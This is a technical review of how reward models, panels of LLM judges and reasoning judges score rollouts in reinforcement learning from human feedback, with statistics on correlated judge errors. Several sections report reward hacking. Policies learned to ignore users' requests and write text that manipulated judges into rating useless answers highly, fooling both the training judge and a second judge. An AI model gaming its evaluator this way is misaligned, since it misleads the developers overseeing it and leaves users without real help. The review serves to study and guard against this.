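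Few studies have tested ensembles of current models. The largest ensemble members had 1.3 billion parameters in Coste and colleagues' study, 3 billion in Eisenstein and colleagues' and 7 billion in Zhai and colleagues'. Fu and Xue's experiments from October 2026 used base models from 2023 and 2024 with only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. It is therefore uncertain whether the much stronger reward models now in use would gain as much from ensembling as those Coste and colleagues tested.

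Some recent work avoids ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes them as too resource-intensive for language models and estimates uncertainty in other ways. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a single reward model and checks whether small changes to its parameters could turn a rollout's advantage from positive to negative.

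## Panels of judges, shared errors and the need for an outside check

A panel combines several judge verdicts on the same answer. Calling one judge repeatedly averages out the random variation between its verdicts, and calling different judges may also cancel their individual biases. Both approaches require more judge calls, and each call already takes longer than a pass through a reward model, so each extra verdict has to improve accuracy enough to justify the added time.

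### Calling one judge several times

A judge samples its verdict from a probability distribution, so it may give the same answer a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. Suppose its score is the answer's true quality plus a bias $b$ that is the same on every call, plus random noise with variance $s^2$. The mean of $k$ calls has a noise variance of $s^2/k$ but still has bias $b$, so more calls give a better estimate of the judge's average score, which may still differ from the true quality.

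Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the benefit on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2. Each example has a prompt, one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 and is counted as right if the correct answer alone has the highest mean score. Lail and Markham also tried adding a one-sentence criterion for the type of task. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate.

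| Judge | Calls per answer | Accuracy | Accuracy with criterion | Cost without / with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 1.0× / 1.1× |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 83.6% | 5.0× / 5.3× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 1.1× / 1.2× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 82.7% | 83.4% | 5.1× / 5.4× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2% | 81.5% | 1.2× / 1.2× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 84.8% | 85.8% | 1.3× / 1.3× |
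| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 71.4% | not tested | 0.4× |

Costs are given as multiples of the cost of scoring each answer once with GPT-5.4. Eight calls cost about five times as much as one because the provider charges only once for reading the prompt and answer. The best result, from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, is 13.5 points higher than the better of the two large models scored with a single call, at 1.3 times the baseline cost.

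Smaller models gained more from repeated calls. Within the GPT-5.4 family, going from one call to eight added 9.8 points for the full model, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano. Three calls gave about 70% of the gain. In a DeepSeek-sized step of 512 rollouts, making three calls per rollout instead of eight would reduce the number of verdicts from 4,096 to 1,536.

Part of the gain arises because the test counts every tie for first place as an error. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of examples with one call but only 4.5% with eight. If every tie were between the correct answer and one other, and a coin toss settled it, one call would score about 82% and eight calls about 84%. This estimate of the benefit is pessimistic because some ties involve three answers or only wrong ones, but it suggests that much of the 9.8-point gain comes from breaking ties. Breaking ties is still useful in training, because rollouts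 with equal scores get equal advantages.

Including the criterion adds almost nothing to the cost. With a single GPT-5.4 call, it helped mainly in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.2%. With eight calls, it still raised overall accuracy by 2.1 points. RewardBench 2 labels each prompt with its category, but a training pipeline would first have to work out which criterion applies. Showing the judge an example that already had a score added one or two points with a single call but almost nothing with eight.

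Calling the same judge repeatedly does not correct its systematic weaknesses. On prompts with precise formatting requirements, GPT-5.4 reached 48.8% with eight calls and the criterion, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 68.1%. For errors of this kind, using a different judge helps more than calling the same one again.

### Adding different judges

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from different families instead of one large judge. Across six datasets, their panel outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. It also showed less of the bias that arises when a judge evaluates its own model's output. The approach depends on the judges making different errors.

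Let $e_j$ be the error of judge $j$, the difference between its score and the answer's true quality. Assume each of the $J$ judges has the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the summed errors has two parts. Each of the $J$ judges contributes its own variance $\sigma^2$, and each of the $J(J-1)$ ordered pairs of judges contributes a covariance, which averages $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the panel's average error $\bar e$:

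$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

With independent judges $\rho$ is zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/J$. The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would give the same variance as the actual panel:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

As $J$ grows, $J_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it. The formula also applies to repeated calls to one judge, where $\rho$ is the share of the error variance that comes from error common to all calls.

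Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 human annotators served as the correct label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was

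$$\frac{9}{1 + 8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

At that correlation, no panel could exceed $1/0.391 = 2.56$, however large. The table shows how quickly the gain from adding judges shrinks and how much a lower correlation would help.

| Judges in the panel | Effective number at $\rho = 0$ | At $\rho = 0.2$ | At $\rho = 0.391$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 |
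| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 2.52 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 |

Nine judges with Kohli's correlation reduce the typical error only to about two thirds of a single judge's, and the last four judges contribute very little of that reduction. Nine independent judges would reduce the error to a third.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of those 51 items, all nine chose the same wrong label. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, so 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

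The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns voting independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. The best judge beat the panel on the other three datasets. RewardBench, in which judges pick the better of two answers, was the closest of these to reward scoring, and the panel scored 92.7% on it against 95.5% for its best member. These results are consistent with those of Verga and colleagues, who compared their panel with a large outside judge. Beating the panel's best member is harder, and a developer needs correct labels to know which member that is.

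Ambiguous sentence pairs explain only a little of the correlation between the judges' errors. On these pairs, an "error" may be a reasonable reading that most annotators did not choose. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators count as four to six independent ones on these datasets, about twice as many as the nine models.

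The obvious remedies did not help. Pairs of models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The effective number fell to 1.93 with only the best model from each developer, and to 1.94 when the judges were asked to reason before answering, because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes more often. A team that wants a diverse panel therefore has to measure the correlation on its own task. All of Kohli's tasks had a small set of possible verdicts, so the correlation could be different for grading essays or long conversations.

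### Can better weights rescue a panel?

Kohli tried to improve on the majority vote by giving some judges more weight. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Another weights judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct labels. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges on any dataset. A third method, which also accounted for correlations between the judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on another dataset.

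*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) had more success with weights that change from one example to the next. It used six small judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters and recorded the probability each judge gave to every possible score. Two judges may both give a 4, one with near certainty and the other with 3 and 5 almost as likely. Averaging their scores discards that difference. In *JudgeMoE*, a small network takes the six distributions as input and sets a weight for each judge. The method then multiplies the weighted distributions together and takes the expected score.

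In the ten original settings, each a dataset paired with a score range, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.304 with equal weights and 0.383 with learned weights. The best single judge in each setting averaged 0.341, and the learned weights' lead over it could have been due to chance. With six more settings, the lead averaged 0.039 and was statistically significant, although some settings share examples, so they aren't independent tests. The network learned its weights from human scores, which gave it information about the judges' errors that the votes alone do not contain.

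### Training one judge to imitate a panel

If nine judges are only about as useful as two, most of the money spent on a panel is wasted, and a cheaper imitation may work nearly as well. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a single 14-billion-parameter model to write out an entire panel discussion.

Qian and colleagues first had a panel of large models compare pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. Each panel member gave an independent verdict with a confidence rating. If the members disagreed, they read one another's arguments and could revise their verdicts. If they still disagreed, a final judge decided. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human vote and fine-tuned a small model to reproduce them.

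Reinforcement learning then rewarded the small model for correct verdicts, useful changes of position, efficient discussion and the right format. The training code gave more weight to whichever reward was furthest below its target, because the model learned the format within about 50 steps while correctness kept improving.

| Scorer | Parameters | Accuracy on RewardBench | Time for 100 comparisons |
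|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of large models | 260 billion | 94.5% | 2.9 minutes |
| JudgePanel | 14 billion | 91.3% | 1.5 minutes |
| Think-J, a single reasoning judge | 32 billion | 90.5% | 1.0 minute |

The imitation uses about a nineteenth of the parameters but still takes half as long, because it has to write every speaker's part. It takes 1.5 minutes to judge a hundred pairwise comparisons. A DeepSeek-sized step has 3,840 of them, which would take nearly an hour on the same hardware, so training on the imitation's verdicts would require running many copies in parallel.

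Models seem to learn something from the discussions that they don't learn from separate verdicts. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on the discussions scored 83.8% on RM-Bench, the test of small content errors, compared with 78.6% for one trained on majority votes without discussion and 77.6% for one trained on a single judge's reasoning. But the three speakers in the trained model share one set of parameters. Qian and colleagues didn't measure how correlated the speakers' errors are, and there is little reason to expect them to be more independent than the original panel's.

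A reward model can learn a panel's judgments and use even less compute, since it writes no text. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used a group of judges guided by human annotators to label preference data, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. The reward model scored higher than the combined judges on RewardBench 2 (86.5% to 83.2%) and on a test of human preferences (79.8% to 75.7%). The judges did better on the two benchmarks that focus on objective correctness, where working through the problem should help most.

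### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Many training methods treat disagreement as a warning, including the variance penalty described for ensembles of reward models. Afrin and Shihab explain what the warning covers. Split each judge's error into a part $c$ that all judges share and a part $u_j$ that belongs to one judge, and assume that these parts are independent of one another. Let $D$ be the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. Then

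$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

The shared part dominates the first formula and is absent from the second, so a panel whose judges agree more can be much less reliable. Suppose the errors of five judges are entirely individual, with $\operatorname{Var}(u)=1$. Their average disagreement is 0.8, but most of the errors cancel and the variance of the mean error is only 0.2. Now suppose the five judges have $\operatorname{Var}(c)=0.9$ and $\operatorname{Var}(u)=0.1$. Each is exactly as accurate as before and the average disagreement falls to 0.08, but the variance of the mean error rises to 0.92.

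Repeated calls to the same judge share that judge's bias. When Lail and Markham made such calls, the spread of the scores was only a weak sign of a wrong judgment. It separated wrong judgments from right ones with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

More elaborate statistics on the scores can't correct an error shared by every judge in a panel or every reward model in an ensemble, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Five scores of 8 out of 10 may belong to an answer that deserves an 8, or to one that deserves a 5 but contains something that makes every judge add three points. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors behave.

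Optimization makes shared errors more harmful, because it searches for them. Suppose a generator produces $K$ answers and the panel picks the one with the highest mean score. Let $v$ be the variance of the panel's mean error, and assume that the errors are no more prone to extremes than a bell curve. The probability that one answer's error exceeds $t$ is then at most about $e^{-t^2/2v}$, so errors of that size start to appear when $K$ reaches roughly $e^{t^2/2v}$. Solving for $t$ gives the form of Afrin and Shihab's bound:

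$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score} - \text{quality of the chosen answer}\big] \le \bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Here $\bar b$ is an offset shared by every answer to the prompt, so it inflates the score but doesn't affect the choice. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, and we use Kohli's effective number of 2.18, the square root is about 1.6 points for $K=16$. With nine independent judges it would be 0.8. The bound grows slowly, since doubling it from $K=16$ would take $16^4$, or 65,536, answers. But it keeps growing as $K$ increases, and a larger panel cannot reduce $v$ below the variance of the shared error.

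The result applies most directly to choosing among answers from a fixed model. It extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors stay as well behaved as before. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the panel, so reinforcement learning could exploit the errors faster than the formula predicts.

### How much an ensemble helped in a small audit

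Afrin and Shihab tested the theory on grade-school mathematics problems, where an exact check of the answer supplies the outside evidence. A very small model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five learned scorers rated them. Afrin and Shihab then compared all 31 possible combinations of scorers on 120 test problems.

Combining all five scorers reduced the inflation of the chosen answer's score by 0.107 compared with the average single scorer. It improved the choice itself much less, raising the share of problems with a correct chosen answer by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

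No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain mean. Selecting by the mean gave a correct answer on 12 of the 120 problems. The minimum, the variance penalty and a rule that gave less weight to scorers with correlated errors each got 13, and the best single scorer got 9. A perfect selector would have got 44, the number of problems for which the small model had written at least one correct answer.

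Only one problem separated the mean from three of its rivals, so the audit can't rule out a modest advantage for any of them. It also covers a single kind of task and a generator whose answers were correct only 3% of the time. It does show that five scorers together missed most of the available correct answers. In a related test, the effective number for a panel of four was about 1.5.

Outside evidence has its own errors, and these can distort the measurement of a panel. If a developer treats one stronger judge as the truth, any noise in that judge's scores appears in the estimated error of every panel member, exactly as a shared error would. Two outside sources with independent errors avoid this, because noise in only one of them averages out when the developer multiplies the two sets of estimated errors. Independence is hard to find among language models, though, and the two outside judges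 in Afrin and Shihab's test also disagreed, with a rank correlation between their scores of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Where a task allows an exact check, pairing that check with a judge is more credible than using two judges.

Afrin and Shihab derived a formal upper limit on the error that search can exploit, based on pairs of answers with outside quality ratings. With 80 pairs the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

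### Testing a judge on answers to the same prompt

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings over a large set of prompts and answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this can be misleading. Some prompts get good answers from every model, while others get poor ones. If a judge's scores reflect only this difference between prompts, they will correlate well with the ratings overall but won't identify the best of four answers to the same prompt.

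In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall correlation between its scores and the reference ratings was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the ratings lowered the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

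The judge also used only about 20 of the available scores, so it gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of the pairs. Asking it to compare two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. That set included 500 very easy pairs, which inflate the result. When Landesberg compared all pairs among four answers and accounted for the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

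Other judges had the same gap to different degrees. Landesberg tested five on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

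Landesberg tested choices among finished answers and did no reinforcement learning. But the work is closely related to training, because GRPO subtracts each prompt's average score, which removes any information in the judge's scores about which prompts are easy.

The choice of test answers matters as much as the choice of statistic. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, the same GPT-5 judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and the share of the possible gain it captured rose from 21% to 67%. Rollouts in a training group all come from one policy and tend to be more alike than those test answers. The closest match was a pilot in which one model wrote all the answers. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. That figure is imprecise because the pilot had only 24 prompts, but the result is a good reason to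 test a judge on rollouts from the policy it will train.

Rescaling a weak judge's scores to match human ratings does little to improve its choices. It raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges but left the quality of their choices almost unchanged, because a rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change which response scores highest.

### Fresh human labels during training

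A judge that passes such a test may fail it later, because training changes the policy's answers. To deal with this, the AI company Reflection collected new human labels throughout the development of its open-weight model Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Every two weeks, annotators compared answers from the latest versions of Beam with those from competing models on 200 to 300 prompts. They stated an overall preference and rated nine attributes, such as correctness, coverage, focus and tone. Five people labeled each pair, and Reflection averaged the labels from the three who agreed most closely. This reduces noise but also hides cases where people want different things.

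The labels showed that people's preferences changed as Beam improved. Coverage influenced preferences most when early versions left out parts of what users asked for. Later, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. A judge fitted to the early labels would have kept rewarding longer, more complete answers after people had started to prefer concise ones.

Reflection used the human labels to recalibrate two judges. One supplied the reward in training by comparing each rollout with a fixed answer from another model. The other judged regular contests between versions of Beam and six other models. For the contest judge, Reflection ran an automatic search for the prompt wording that made its verdicts best match part of the labels. The recalibrated judge agreed with people better than people agreed with one another.

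Developers also use human labels to set the strength of individual penalties. After training on tasks that required clarifying questions, Beam began to ask unnecessary ones in ordinary conversation. Reflection added two graders, one to flag needless content and one to flag withheld content, and weighted each of their warnings by how often human labelers confirmed it. Beam then asked fewer unnecessary questions.

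In the first version of the training recipe, Beam's contest score peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. In the second, the score levelled off early. Reflection then switched to stronger judges and comparison answers and fixed the hacks it had found, and in the third version the score rose throughout training. The contest judge then predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with the competing model GLM-5.2, and the win rate with human raters was 56.3%.

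A match that close involves some luck, because if the raters judged 300 prompts, the measured win rate would have a standard error of about 3 points. This is also a single comparison, and Reflection changed several things between recipes, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the regular labels. The two judges learned from the same annotators and could share their errors, as the gold judges in some of the ensemble experiments did. The final human comparison is stronger evidence because neither judge had helped those raters choose answers.

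Human annotators label far fewer answers than training produces. One round of 300 prompts with five annotators each yields 1,500 preferences per comparison model, while Beam's whole reinforcement learning campaign generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. People could never score a meaningful share of those rollouts, but Reflection needed only a few hundred well-chosen comparisons to find that its judges' priorities were out of date.

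## Judges that reason before they score

A reasoning judge writes out an analysis of the answer before giving a score. It uses its extra computation on a single verdict, whereas a panel uses it to produce more verdicts, many of which repeat the same errors. The analysis usually makes the judge more accurate on test sets, but it can add hundreds of tokens per rollout, so a training team needs to know whether it also leads to a better policy.

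### How developers train a reasoning judge

A general reasoning model with a judging prompt can serve as a judge, but training makes it much better. Developers usually start with distillation, in which a stronger judge grades many answers and a smaller model is fine-tuned to reproduce both its reasoning and its scores. They then train the smaller model with reinforcement learning. It samples several verdicts on the same answer, a program compares each verdict with the known label, and GRPO reinforces the verdicts that came closest. The label allows the program to check verdicts exactly, even when there is no exact way to check the answers themselves.

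Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges this way on about 164,000 answers that a stronger judge had scored from 0 to 9. With $s$ for the label and $\hat s$ for the small judge's score, the reward was

$$r(s,\hat s) = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

and a verdict without a valid score received −1. If the label is 8, a score of 6 earns 0.95 and a score of 2 earns 0.56.

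Most of the improvement here came from distillation. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the judge to finish its verdicts properly, which cut malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite with a 4-billion-parameter judge of creative writing, whose accuracy rose from 60.0% before training to 64.7% with distillation alone and 83.2% with reinforcement learning alone. The source of the reasoning probably explains the difference. Liu's small judges copied the reasoning of the model that had supplied the labels. Raychev's labels came from a judge that writes no reasoning, so the reasoning had to come from another model, whose judgments may have matched the labels less well.

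Judges that compare two answers often predict several labels at once. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes a judge with 235 billion parameters that first reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both answers. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its training reward was

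$$R = -10\,I_{\text{format}} - |\hat h_1 - h_1| - |\hat h_2 - h_2| - |\hat q - q|$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the labeled helpfulness scores, $q$ is the labeled ranking, hats mark the judge's predictions, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the verdict breaks the required format. If the labels are 4, 2 and 2 and the judge predicts 4, 3 and 3, the reward is −2.

Partial credit of this kind matters because a judge's sampled verdicts often agree. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), all the verdicts sampled for a pair favored the same answer in 78% of groups. A reward based only on picking the right answer would have given those groups no advantages, so the judge also lost points when its scores were far from the labels. The training code did not divide by the standard deviation, since doing so would have turned tiny differences between these verdicts into large advantages.

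### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The simplest judge reads one answer and scores it. Reflection tried this for Beam and found that the scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. On a scale from 0 to 9, that would leave 16 rollouts sharing about three whole-number scores. GRPO largely corrects for a narrow range by dividing by the standard deviation, but this can't separate tied rollouts, and it amplifies random variation between verdicts along with the real differences.

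A stronger judge doesn't necessarily give more accurate scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on descriptions of simulated landings. The stronger judge was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the weaker one when ranking the descriptions, but 1.8 points less accurate when scoring them. Its scores bunched at the extremes, with 731 descriptions receiving a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs tied, compared with only 2.7% when it ranked them.

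Comparing two answers directly can recover much of the information lost when a judge gives them the same score. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge compared pairs of answers that differed in quality but that it had scored the same, and it picked the better one 78.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues reduced ties while still scoring each answer on its own. They used the expected score, which is the average of all possible scores weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

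Comparing every pair of rollouts makes training much slower. Liu and colleagues sampled 8 rollouts per prompt, which gives 28 pairs, and rewarded each rollout with its win rate against the other seven. Training took about six times as long as with single scores on the same hardware. Their standard run lasted 120 hours, so the same run with pairwise judging would take about a month. They therefore tested pairwise judging with only one size of judge and one policy.

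Several teams have found ways to compare answers with less compute. *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranges the 16 rollouts for a prompt in a ring and compares each one only with the next, so every rollout appears in two comparisons, once as the first answer and once as the second. This takes 16 judge calls per prompt, instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each rollout's reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If the two answers in a comparison get the same score, the judge's ranking is used to adjust their scores. For example, if both score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first answer's score rises to 5.5 and the second's falls to 2.5. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to comparing all pairs to improve the quality of the reward.

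Beam's comparisons with a fixed answer also need only one call per rollout. The judge returns one of five levels, from strongly worse to strongly better. Reflection fixed the order of the two answers for each prompt, so any preference for the first position affects the whole group about equally and cancels out. Reflection also tried using the judge's probability of preferring the rollout as the reward, but this gave nearly the maximum reward for trivial differences.

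The fixed answer that rollouts are compared against must be hard to beat. When Reflection used weak answers, nearly all rollouts won from the start, and answers from mid-sized models no longer distinguished between rollouts by the end of training. The problem is worse with only two reward levels. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) trains a judge that can also declare a tie, then gives 1 to any rollout at least as good as a reference answer and 0 to the rest. Once all the rollouts for a prompt match or beat the reference, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

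In *RewardAnything* (2025), the judge scores and ranks the whole group of answers in one call. In *IRPM* (2026), the judge scores each answer separately but is trained on pairs. During training, it samples several evaluations of the preferred answer and several of the rejected one, and its reward depends on how the two sets compare.

| What the judge reads in one call | Calls per group of 16 | Calls per step of 32 groups | Main drawback |
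|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 16 | 512 | Scores bunch together and tie |
| Two answers, for every pair | 120 | 3,840 | Calls grow with the square of the group size |
| Two neighbors in a ring | 16 | 512 | Each reward depends on two comparisons |
| One answer and a fixed reference | 16 | 512 | Rollouts tie once most of them beat the reference |
| The whole group | 1 | 32 | Every reward depends on one long verdict |

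### Training policies with and without reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, ran the most thorough test of whether a judge's reasoning helps the policy. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, at its highest reasoning effort. It labeled the data for training smaller judges and later scored the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. The smaller judges were Qwen3 models. Those that scored directly had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and those that reasoned first had 1.7 to 8 billion. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B and trained for up to 1,200 steps.

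Every judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking. The policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger judge generally delayed the decline and raised the peak gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline. KL penalties with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 didn't prevent it either, much as Gao and colleagues had found for reward models. Rubrics that the gold judge had written for each prompt also failed to prevent it.

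The gold score rose throughout training with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A judge's agreement with the gold judge predicted this result poorly, as the table shows. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
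| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled first | 85.9 | Rose throughout |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled first | 89.3 | Rose throughout |

The judge with rubrics failed even though it agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did. Reasoning judges that had never copied the gold judge's reasoning also failed, so reasoning was not enough by itself. Size also mattered. A reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters led to milder hacking than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the gold score still declined.

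Longer reasoning helped. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on gold reasoning of different lengths. At low effort the judge wrote about 43 tokens per verdict and its agreement was 79.9. At medium effort it wrote 200 tokens and reached 86.0, and at high effort it wrote 982 tokens and reached 89.3. Policies trained with the low-effort judge hacked it most severely. Those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, but on average not as well as those trained with the high-effort judge. For the 512 rollouts of a DeepSeek-sized step, the high-effort judge would write about 500,000 tokens and the low-effort judge about 22,000.

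This reasoning took as much hardware as training the policy. Four nodes with eight Nvidia A100 processors each trained the policy, and another four ran only the judge. Over 120 hours, they used 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. Training the judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 more, based on the times Liu and colleagues give for each stage, but a team does this only once per judge. The judge's share is unsurprising, since it had to grade every rollout and could write up to 4,096 tokens about an answer of at most 2,048.

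### High scores from gaming the judges

Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the high gold scores and found that the policies had learned to game the judge. In the 100 or so answers they examined, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge consistently ignored the user's request and wrote text that manipulated the judge into giving a useless answer a high score.

The gold judge's instructions already warned against answers designed to earn a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times, adding rules against this specific behavior, but the judge still did not detect it.

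The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 and close to the 92.4% of o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2025, and 39.1% on hard technical prompts. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge had learned similar tricks. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8% and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a much larger model from the Llama family, scored only 8.2%. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

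These results undermine the usual test for reward hacking. Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimization because the training score rose while the gold score fell. Here both scores rose because the policy had found weaknesses that both judges shared, so a team tracking only the scores would have thought training was going well. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of quality, although a low one is good evidence of a problem. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues' main comparison shows which judges led to high gold scores, but not which would have produced the most useful model.

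A judge that was not used in training may not be independent of the judges that were. Arena-Hard differed from training in its judge (GPT-4.1), its prompts and its use of comparisons instead of scores. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and the small Qwen judge was trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A judge from another developer might have been harder to fool, although the panel studies give little reason to expect this.

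The scores showed two warning signs. The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policy had learned a trick. It is also suspicious that an old 8-billion-parameter model scores about as well as o3. Neither sign is proof, but either is a good reason to read some of the answers.

Researchers often use a second judge to evaluate a policy trained with the first. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the training judge and a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to grade the results. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, its method beat the strongest alternative by 3.8 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The larger model should catch many of the small judge's mistakes, but both were Qwen models grading answers against rubrics, so the gain would be more convincing if doctors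 had confirmed it.

### Evidence for and against reasoning in other training runs

Raychev and colleagues compared the two kinds of judge on short stories and got the opposite result. They used votes on Reddit stories to train a gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that gives its verdict without reasoning. They used this judge to label the data for smaller Qwen3 judges, then used the smaller judges to train policies by online direct preference optimization. In this method, the policy writes two answers, the judge picks one, and the update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

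At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than the judges that answered directly. Yet policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating in 7 of 8 matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges.

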